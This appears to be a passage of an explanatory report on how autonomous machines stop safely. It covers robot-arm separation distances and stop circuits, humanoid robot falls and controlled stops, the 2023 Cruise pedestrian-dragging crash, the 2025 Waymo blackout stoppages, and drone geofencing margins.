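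Suppose a scanner and its controller take 0.1 seconds to respond and the robot arm takes another 0.4 seconds to brake. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that half second, so the scanner must detect the person at least 0.8 metres from the hazard, before any extra allowances are added. If workers could reach 0.6 metres over the beam before it detected their legs, the minimum distance would increase to 1.4 metres.

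Speed and load affect the result by changing the braking time. With the same braking force, an arm moving twice as fast takes twice as long to stop, and an arm with 50% more moving mass takes 50% longer. The arm also travels while it brakes. If the scanner measures the distance to the moving arm rather than to the edge of the area the arm can reach, the formula needs an extra term for this travel. The table assumes that the arm starts at 1 metre per second, moves straight towards the person and slows at a constant rate.

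| Arm | Braking time | Total time *T* | Person's approach (*K* × *T*) | Arm's own travel | Sum before supplements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed and load | 0.4 s | 0.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 1.10 m |
| Moving mass up by half | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.12 m | 0.40 m | 1.52 m |
| Speed doubled | 0.8 s | 0.9 s | 1.44 m | 1.00 m | 2.44 m |
| Both changes | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 2.08 m | 1.40 m | 3.48 m |

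Doubling the speed more than triples the distance the arm travels before it stops. A factory that speeds up its robot or fits a heavier gripper therefore has to measure the stopping time again and may have to move its scanners. According to Pilz, whoever measures it must use the highest of ten readings.

This distance protects only people who behave as the formula assumes. ISO 13855 does not consider running, jumping or falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. In the example, somebody running at 4 metres per second would cover the 0.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, when the arm would still be moving at three quarters of its original speed.

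### Why the circuit sits outside the learned policy

Suppose a trained neural network controls the box-stacking arm by sending the drives a stream of commands, such as target positions for each joint. Once the stop circuit has removed torque, the drives cannot carry out any of these commands, whether the network has learned to obey stop signals, ignore them or move in ways nobody foresaw. An assessor can therefore calculate the circuit's failure rate and test the button without examining the network.

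This holds only if the policy cannot influence the circuit. Hauke and colleagues recommend separating safety functions from ordinary ones in both hardware and software, or at least strictly controlling the connections between them. Ordinary software must not overwrite safety-related values, and safety signals must always take priority. For example, the arm should run only when the safety controller permits it, whatever the policy requests. If either the controller's permission or the policy's request were enough, the policy could run the arm without the controller's permission.

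The policy can still affect how far the arm travels after someone presses the button, because it sets the arm's speed and posture at that moment. If it learned to move the arm faster than in the stopping tests, the calculated separation distance would be too short. Drives can prevent this with a function called safely-limited speed, which enforces a speed cap outside the policy.

Some engineers also want AI to trigger stops. *Survey on embodied AI for industry* (2026) calls for robots that predict where workers will move and then slow down, change their path or make an emergency stop. In this report's terms, that emergency stop would be a protective stop, because no person triggers it. A designer could connect such a predictor to the stop circuit as another trigger, as long as it could not block the button or the other safeguards. The circuit would reliably remove power whenever the predictor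 raised an alarm, but it could not compensate if the predictor missed a worker.

### What the emergency stop cannot guarantee

An emergency stop does nothing until somebody presses it. If a colleague takes one second to notice the danger and reach the button, a person walking towards the arm covers 1.6 metres in that time and another 0.8 metres while the arm stops. The colleague may not be watching at all. This is one reason ISO 13850, like the Machinery Regulation, treats the emergency stop only as a backup.

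Accident records suggest that many victims are already close to the robot when an accident begins. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents in which robots injured workers in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. About 43 per cent happened during maintenance and 46 per cent during operation, mostly in abnormal tasks such as removing foreign material without properly stopping the robot. A worker with a hand in the gripper is already inside any separation distance, and may be unable to reach a button at the gate. The figures cannot show how often emergency stops prevent injuries, because the study covered only accidents that caused them.

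Fences and scanners do not fully solve this problem. Somebody can trigger a stop by walking through a scanner's detection zone, then stand past the zone, next to the arm. If a person's whole body can fit inside the protected space, ISO 13855 requires additional measures against an unexpected restart.

Stopping the arm may also leave a person trapped. In 52 per cent of the Korean accidents, the robot caught or crushed the worker; another 36 per cent were collisions. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a 1984 death in which a hydraulic robot trapped a die-casting operator against a steel safety bar. The operator had 15 years of experience in the trade and had completed a week of robotics training three weeks earlier. A presentation by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a similar accident in which a robot finished its automatic cycle and pinned an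 employee against a guardrail.

In such a case, cutting the power and applying the brakes can leave the arm pressing on the person. Somebody then has to release the brakes by hand, open the gripper or drive the arm backwards. ISO 13850 requires that the emergency stop not hinder the release of trapped people, and it allows the stop to trigger a reversal of movement, but it does not cover how to design one. The latch can also delay a rescue because it blocks start commands for the movements it has stopped. Unless the designer has provided a separate release function, rescuers may have to reset the button before they can drive the arm away.

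Energy also remains in the machine after the power goes off. OSHA's technical manual on industrial robots lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders among the sources, and warns that a loss of hydraulic pressure can drop an arm on a worker. Some parts may need to stay powered to keep people safe, because a magnetic gripper that lost its current along with the motors could drop a steel plate on someone nearby.

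## Humanoid robots: when cutting the power makes the machine fall

An industrial arm is bolted to the floor, and brakes can hold its joints once the power is off. But a humanoid robot on two legs stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

### Active balance

A standing object is stable as long as its centre of gravity is above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. For a two-legged robot, that area is little more than two footprints and the gap between them. Sensors measure the robot's tilt, its rotation and the angle of each joint, and many times a second a controller uses these readings to adjust the motors in the legs and trunk. Walking is harder because the centre of gravity keeps moving beyond the supporting foot, and the other foot has to land in the right place to stop the robot falling.

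A category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, ends the corrections that keep a humanoid balanced. If the joints go limp, the knees fold and the robot collapses. If brakes lock the joints, the rigid robot may topple over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which presents the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, points out that braking and switching off every joint is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but not necessarily for a humanoid. A category 0 stop may therefore breach the Machinery Regulation's duty to stop without creating additional risks.

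### The energy of a fall

The average current humanoid is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to Prather and Keller. If a 65-kilogram robot has its centre of gravity 0.9 metres above the floor, gravity can release about 570 joules (mass × gravitational acceleration × height, or 65 × 9.81 × 0.9). A fall from standing releases slightly less, because the centre of gravity of a robot lying on the floor is still perhaps 10 centimetres up. Walking at 1.5 metres per second adds about 73 joules of kinetic energy.

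This is enough energy to hurt somebody badly, but the harm depends on how much of it reaches the person, which part of the body the robot hits and how quickly the contact stops the robot. If a single contact absorbed all 570 joules within 1 centimetre, the average force would be 57,000 newtons, or 5,700 newtons over 10 centimetres. A glancing blow from a forearm would pass on only a fraction of the energy. After the impact, the robot's weight may also trap a small child or an elderly person underneath it, a risk the energy figure does not measure.

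### Crouching before the power goes off

One solution is a category 1 stop, which lowers the robot before removing the power. The robot puts both feet down, bends its knees and lowers its trunk until it rests stably, for example on its knees and hands. The safety controller then cuts the power. With the centre of gravity at 0.4 metres, a fall could release only about 255 joules, and a well-chosen posture should release less.

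The battery, motor drives, tilt and joint sensors and balance software have to keep working during the descent, so a crouch doesn't help if the robot is stopping because one of them has failed. The designer must also decide when the power goes off. A fixed timer may cut it while the robot is halfway down, but a controller that waits until the robot has settled may leave the power on indefinitely if something blocks the descent, such as a person's leg.

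Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoid Digit moves containers in warehouses and factories, took several generations to reach a category 1 stop. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if communication failed. The company later put a safety controller on board, which can step in if the main control system makes an error, and added a category 1 stop that also applies when the connection is lost. It does not describe Digit's final posture.

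Digit's onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That level limits how often the circuit may fail dangerously, but it does not show that Digit will keep its balance while it stops. Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall even when every part is working, depending on its posture and surroundings at that moment. They prefer to measure how often the whole manoeuvre succeeds, but no standard test for this existed when they wrote.

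### Standing still under power

A robot can also stop upright and leave its motors on. The equipment needed for the crouch must then keep working for as long as the robot stands, so a low battery becomes a safety problem. A powered standstill also resembles a category 2 stop, which ISO 13850 does not accept as an emergency stop.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, chose this end state for the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about 1.3 metres tall and weighing roughly 35 kilograms. Their robot took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another spot and released it. The researchers recorded the robot's movements, then simulated a stop from many moments in the recordings to see whether the robot would reach a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a neural network on the results to predict whether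 a stop would succeed.

On five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94.1 per cent of the states from which a stop would fail and 70.0 per cent of those from which it would succeed. In simulation, the typical failure was a collision rather than a fall. The legs stood still, but the arms hit something while moving to their default position, so a fixed end posture can itself create a hazard.

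Sun and colleagues suggest that their monitor can meet SIL 2, a reliability grade comparable to performance level d, because it can detect more than 99 per cent of unsafe states. This claim is premature. The result comes from simulation, at a setting where the monitor recognised only 62 per cent of safe states, and SIL 2 is based on the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which the share of correct predictions does not measure.

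### Choosing between a stop and a fall

A robot that is running or turning sharply may be unable to stop without falling. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to bring a G1 humanoid to a standstill and two networks to estimate whether the policy can succeed. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five control steps (a tenth of a second). Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the motors only resist movement as the robot falls.

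The stopping policy succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated attempts that started from recorded human movements. Success stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 metres per second and dropped between 2 and 3 metres per second.

Checking whether to attempt a stop can make the robot go down more often. In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 failed when the robot always tried to stay upright. The strictest check approved only 31 of these, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. By that count, the robot would go down at least 2,257 times with the check, compared with at most 797 without it. The check is worthwhile only if a damped fall is much less dangerous than a failed attempt to stand, and the experiment did not measure the danger to bystanders.

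Long and colleagues also tested the stopping policy on a real G1, triggering 30 stops near the riskiest moment of each of five movements. The stops failed 3, 1 and 1 times on the three movements with the lowest predicted danger, about half the time on the fourth, and 28 times on the movement with the highest. This pattern supports the method. However, the researchers had not logged the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the output of the same networks that had produced the predictions, so the test was not fully independent.

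### Trained falling

Damping is a crude way to control a fall. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 to fall with less damage. A small network monitors the robot's tilt, rotation and joints, and passes control to a falling policy about 0.4 seconds before impact. The training reward penalised contact forces, weighting those on the head and hands at 1,000 and those on sturdy parts such as the torso and thighs at 0.5.

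In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force averaged 1,279 newtons with the fall policy, 3,138 newtons with damping and 4,036 newtons when the walking policy kept running. The benefit was smaller on the real robot, where peak impulse, which combines force and duration, was 286.1 newton-seconds, 22.1 per cent less than with damping. The fall policy is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, which rules out stairs.

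These numbers describe damage to the robot. The reward contains no term for a bystander, and a robot that throws out an arm to protect its head could hit the person beside it. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a falling person may sacrifice an arm to protect the head, but a break anywhere on a commercial robot means repairs and lost income. Owners have good reason to train for this, but the safety duty covers other people too. Engineers could add a penalty for hitting somebody, but the policy would then need data on people's positions, and the SafeFall policy uses only the robot's internal sensors.

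*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes another policy, which combines avoiding falls, softening them and standing up again. After an emergency stop, a separate control would have to keep the robot from standing up until somebody restarts it.

A trained fall requires a working battery, drives, sensors and computer, but padding works without them. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes soft protectors for humanoids and tests that included cutting the power while the robot danced. Padding reduces the force of an impact by making the robot stop over a longer distance, but a padded robot can still knock somebody over or pin them down.

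### Keeping people out of reach

The remaining option is to make sure that nobody is where the robot could land. As an illustration rather than a proposed requirement, Prather and Keller describe a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in the direction of travel. When a person enters the zone, the robot would plant both feet and adopt a posture that would make it fall away from them if it lost power.

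The zone has to be larger if the person keeps walking while the robot stops. Suppose a robot 1.63 metres tall takes two seconds to detect someone and settle into a safe posture. At the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second used in ISO 13855, the person covers 3.2 metres in that time. Detection therefore has to begin about 4.8 metres away, which is that distance plus the robot's height, without counting the robot's own travel. The 0.4-second warning in Meng and colleagues' system would be far too short for escape, because even someone who reacted instantly would walk only about 0.65 metres.

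A fence does not depend on the robot's balance, sensors or software, although a gate needs a working switch to stop the robot when somebody opens it. Every Digit that Agility has deployed works behind barriers. The company wants the fifth-generation Digit to work near people without barriers, using an onboard Nvidia computer to detect anyone who comes close. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. Without a fence, a missed detection could leave a person within reach of a falling robot.

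### Standards for robots that balance

Existing robot standards mostly assume a base that stays stable without power. In the proposal for a new standard, ISO noted that its standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and its standard for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard is ISO 25785-1. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to publication in 2028. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which the responsible committee comments on the text. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the scope to workplaces that prohibit or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and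 direction are solely under an operator's control. The standard would therefore not cover a humanoid in a home or one that a remote worker steers at all times.

The German standards body DIN lists a European version, which could later become a harmonised standard. But the Machinery Regulation will apply from January 2027, so manufacturers will probably spend more than a year justifying their own methods of stopping their robots.

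The IEEE group recommends developing stability tests first, then using them to set safety thresholds. Its sample tests include pushing a standing robot, making it walk over uneven ground with a load and knocking it down. If a safety rule required a robot to fall away from people, testers could disturb its balance and check where it landed. Prather and Keller acknowledge that nobody can test every combination of task and surroundings, and that good test results may not carry over to real work.

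The report also advises against blocking all use of humanoids until dedicated standards exist. This is reasonable for robots behind barriers. For robots among the public or untrained people, the report calls for an accepted safety standard before deployment.

### China's proposed controls on emotional behavior and intimate contact

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethics of humanoid robots (Global Times, 2026). The proposal covers homes, among other settings, and mainly concerns robots' conduct rather than their motion. Users could switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, and they would have to confirm any intimate physical contact explicitly and in advance. The robot would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it was on. The standard would also limit excessive emotional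 companionship and forbid robots from encouraging emotional dependence.

The ministry is consulting until 9 December on whether to start the project, and no finished text exists. Drafting would take 18 months and involve the manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). IT之家's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* reports that the ministry is also consulting on eight other mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety, which seems more likely to include rules on falls.

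The one-touch control resembles an emergency stop, but the robot would keep its balance and could carry on with its chores. An inspector can easily check that one touch is enough, but defining what the touch must switch off is harder. If a separate program produces the affectionate talk, the switch can disable that program. If one language model produces both the affection and the reminders to take medicine, the switch may do no more than instruct the model to sound neutral, and testing would be needed to show that the instruction works.

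The confirmation requirement limits the robot's authority by making its permission to touch depend on the user. It also has a safer default than an emergency stop, which leaves the machine moving unless someone presses it. Without confirmation, the robot must not make contact. The software therefore has to recognise that a planned movement would be intimate before the robot makes it. Washing a patient or lifting one out of bed might count. A robot has no time to request confirmation before catching someone who has tripped.

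The published summaries do not explain how a person would withdraw a confirmation once contact has begun. Suppose a frail user is leaning on the robot during a hug and switches off the emotional mode. The robot should end the hug, but if it lets go at once, the user may fall.

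## Robotaxis that stopped wrongly: the 2023 Cruise crash and the 2025 San Francisco blackout

Unlike a humanoid, a robotaxi doesn't fall over when its power goes off, but it can block an ambulance if it stops in a traffic lane. If it moves out of the way, it can hit or drag somebody.

### The minimal risk condition

*J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering association SAE International, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its software must be able to bring the car to this condition without help. It may stop the car in its current path, move it out of the traffic lane first, or drive it back to the depot.

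A person who judges that a robot arm is dangerous can press its emergency stop, and the arm halts in a way its designer has already fixed. In a robotaxi, the software chooses when, where and how to stop. All three choices depend on its sensors and map, so a mistake about the surroundings can produce the wrong kind of stop.

The right choice also varies with the vehicle. In Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt at once. In documents filed with California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, said that a car with a moderately serious fault would pull over, while one that had lost its main driving system would brake quickly in its lane.

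Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition of a "minimal risk condition" does not require the risk to be objectively minimal. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), argues that if the condition is whatever state a system can reach, every system always reaches it. He therefore separates the state a system can attain from the state people should expect of it. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys the sensors a car needs to check its path to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the driving system has failed, because the car and the road would still have allowed a stop on the shoulder.

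### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then paused in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

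The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, and Koopman combined Exponent's timeline with one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Times in the table start when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
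| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again and drags her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 mph |

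The second movement was a programmed manoeuvre. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on the type of object, the part of the car that was hit and the likely severity. After a frontal collision like this one, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed put. But the software classified the crash as a side collision of a kind that required the car to pull over to the outermost lane.

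The software followed the second rule because it located the impact on the wrong side of the car. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so low and close that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the tracking data placed her beside the car. The software was also no longer tracking her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the choice of manoeuvre, because the collision rules treated any object that was not a vehicle as a person.

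A second error, this time in the car's map, then caused it to move. The car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to pull over to, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still even after the software had misjudged the collision. This is a severe case of the grounding gap, because the software applied its rules as written to an inaccurate picture of the street.

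Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. A measure that counts dangerous failures of parts, such as the performance level of a stop circuit, would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped because her body was holding back its wheels. After 5.8 seconds, the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state, and it took another three seconds to stop. Koopman says that without this check for mechanical trouble, the car might have gone on for as much as 100 feet.

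Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. It had paused for only a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to intervene. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff's confirmation before moving again, and suggests that public anger over robotaxis that had blocked streets may have influenced the design. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

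California law requires a driver in an injury accident to stop immediately at the scene. An engineer could read that as staying where the car is or as pulling over a few metres ahead, an example of the interpretation gap. Either is acceptable if the only damage is a dented door, but the car must not move if somebody may be under it.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, it had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also suggests that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This seems inconsistent with its own calculation, by which reacting then would have left about two seconds to spare.

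Koopman criticises the car's behaviour before the crash. Its software predicted that the pedestrian would leave the car's lane in time, so the car accelerated while she was crossing. California law requires drivers approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian in it to take due care and to slow down or take other action as necessary. Because the law allows "other action", whether the car broke it is open to dispute, but a slower car would have had more time to stop.

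### The recall and the regulators

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that with the updated software the car would have remained stationary in the October crash. Koopman recommends a general rule that a car must wait for a person's approval before moving after a collision. The filing describes no such rule, only a fix for cases like this one.

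Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 5 to 39 per cent, so the crash fits the higher collision rate better.

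California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and two days later the company paused its driverless fleet everywhere. The department accused Cruise of failing to disclose the car's second movement, which dragged the pedestrian. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel's investigation for the company. Staff played or tried to play a full video, but connection problems probably obscured it in three meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, but they had to rely on the company's own recordings to learn how its control had performed.

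The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, separately investigated whether Cruise cars were careful enough around pedestrians. California's utilities regulator ordered the company to show why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that by January 2024 Cruise's chief executive had resigned and the company had dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff.

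### Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Videos showed Waymo robotaxis stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo (2026) told the utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They recorded 1,593 "stoppage events", which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that this count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and some in which the car may not have needed help. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to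 have mistaken stops for cars, and the number of cars that stopped is unknown.

More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, somebody had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so the lengths of the delays are known only for individual cases.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes several of those cases. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a public transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Another car blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, even though the city had already messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. City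 staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency considers this an undercount because its staff were too busy to report everything.

Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cases where first responders had moved its cars by hand. The fire department's records list three cases where Waymo cars hampered its work. These counts are a poor measure of the harm, since one of the cases was a 40-minute wait for an ambulance.

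The cars could handle dark traffic lights, which they treat as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for an answer. At about 5 pm, these requests began to far exceed their usual volume.

A modest shortage of remote staff can cause long waits. If ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 25 arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute and reaches 150 cars after half an hour. The last car in line will then wait seven and a half minutes. These figures are illustrative, since Waymo did not disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

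Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. They caused little delay when one car reached one broken traffic light, but the whole fleet relied on the same remote staff, so one power cut delayed many cars at once. More cars would have made the queue for confirmations longer.

Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, but most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 pm. Suspending new trips does not clear cars already stuck. The trouble may also have started earlier than Waymo's account suggests. Waymo describes no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. That car may have stopped for another reason.

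Strictly speaking, a car that waits for an answer has not reached a minimal risk condition, because it has not given up its trip. It can still block an ambulance in the same way. Nine days before the blackout, SAE International published the *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), an industry taxonomy to help people describe the different ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

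Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the March hearing, the company apologised and described more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first.

Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. The city disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises, and data on the number, length and location of stops. The city has the better argument. Waymo's changes address a power cut, but an earthquake could also damage roads and phone networks. Officials cannot judge how well the cars would cope with that without knowing how long the last stoppages lasted.

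### Is a stop always the safe default?

The Cruise car did its worst damage by moving when it should have stayed still. A designer who learned only from that crash would make cars stop more readily, which could worsen the kind of harm the Waymo cars caused by standing still during the blackout.

There is still a good case for stopping by default, because stopping is simple. A car can brake in its lane without knowing whether the next lane is free or where the kerb is. *J3016* relies on this kind of stop for the worst failures. If the driving system can no longer control the car, a separate vehicle function should bring it to a controlled stop in its path.

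A stopped car is also predictable. Other drivers can go around a stationary car with its hazard lights on, and rescuers can work beside it. When emergency crews reached the Cruise car, they asked the remote staff to keep it in place while they freed the pedestrian.

Finally, stopping is easier to verify than pulling over. A tester can measure how quickly and how straight a car brakes, but a test of pulling over has to cover different kerbs, cycle lanes, parked cars and map errors. The ISO standard for these manoeuvres, which Senegal's standards body, ASN, summarises in *Systèmes de transport intelligents*, begins with requirements and test procedures for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

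These advantages all concern the act of stopping, not whether the car can safely stay where it stops. A robotaxi that brakes perfectly on a railway crossing has passed the test but is still in danger. Even the Cruise car's final stop was unsafe for the pedestrian, because it left a rear wheel on her legs, as Koopman recounts in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

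Under Smith's stricter proposal, a car that ends its trip should stop outside the traffic lanes unless the vehicle or its surroundings prevent it. If the rule also applied to cars that were only waiting, many of the blackout stops would count as failures, since dark traffic lights do not usually prevent a car from reaching the kerb. In the Cruise crash, however, the rule would have favoured pulling over unless the software detected the person under the car, because the exception protects only people the car detects.

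Koopman's remedy for the Cruise crash, waiting for remote confirmation, is the same mechanism that left Waymo cars standing at intersections during the blackout. It suits collisions better than dark traffic signals because collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once. A car that has hit something could stay still until a person has checked around and underneath it. At a dark signal, a car could wait for a short, fixed time and then cross as it would at a four-way stop, or pull over if it can't cross safely.

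An earthquake would test that arrangement, because cars would request help with collisions and dark traffic signals at the same time. Remote staff would first have to answer the cars that had hit something, and those cars would have to stay still until somebody could look underneath them, even if they were blocking a fire engine.

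## Drones and no-fly zones: warning the pilot or blocking the flight

A small camera drone can usually stop and hover without getting in anyone's way, whereas a robotaxi that stops may block an ambulance. Aviation authorities also describe no-fly zones in coordinates and altitudes, so these limits need little translation before software can apply them. The engineer still has to choose whether the geofence warns the pilot, who then decides what to do, or stops the drone at the boundary regardless of the pilot's commands. Neither EU nor US law generally requires the drone to stop. In January 2025 the Chinese company DJI, the world's leading drone manufacturer, switched most of its drones in the United States from blocking flights to warning pilots.

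### From a published zone to a halted drone

A geofence needs a machine-readable map of the zones. Ireland publishes its zones as a file in GeoJSON, a common format for map shapes. In *UAS Geographical Zones*, the Irish Aviation Authority says the file is a reference that pilots must not use for navigation, and tells them to also check current notices before each flight. A drone that relied on the file alone could therefore miss a restriction.

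In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues temporary flight restrictions for events such as wildfires and large sports matches. A June 2025 presidential order (Federal Register, 2025) gave the agency 180 days to release these restrictions in an open format suited to drone geofencing. *Regulatory Alert*, from the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE), explains that open data should make it easier for manufacturers to build the restrictions into their software.

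The drone or its flight app stores a copy of the map. A satellite receiver estimates the drone's position, and the software repeatedly compares that estimate with the zone boundaries. Fortune (2015) described DJI's version, which warned the pilot through the app when the drone was in or near a restricted area and stopped it from entering. A drone already inside a zone could not take off. According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, a drone approaching from outside automatically slowed down and hovered near the boundary.

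### How far before the line the drone must react

A blocking geofence has to act early, because the drone keeps moving while the software responds and the motors brake. The distance is the one a delivery robot needs to stop, plus an allowance for position error. For a drone flying straight at the boundary at speed *v*, with position error *e*, delay *t* and braking rate *b*, it is

*d* = *e* + *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

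Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its measured position may be wrong by up to 5 metres, and the system takes half a second to respond. To stop in time, the system must start responding 35 metres before the no-fly zone's boundary, which allows 5 metres for the position error, 7.5 for the delay and 22.5 for braking. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds.

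| Speed | Position error | Travel during delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 10 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 5 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| 15 m/s | 5 m | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 35 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 40 m | 55 m |

A fixed 55-metre margin would be safe at all these speeds, but it would keep a slow drone out of a wide strip of airspace where it may legally fly. Software that recalculates the margin from the current speed can let the drone fly closer to the no-fly zone as it slows.

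The position error also keeps the drone out of some lawful airspace. When the drone in the main example estimates that it is 35 metres from the line, it may actually be 30 to 40 metres away. It needs 30 metres to stop, so it will come to rest between 0 and 10 metres short of the line.

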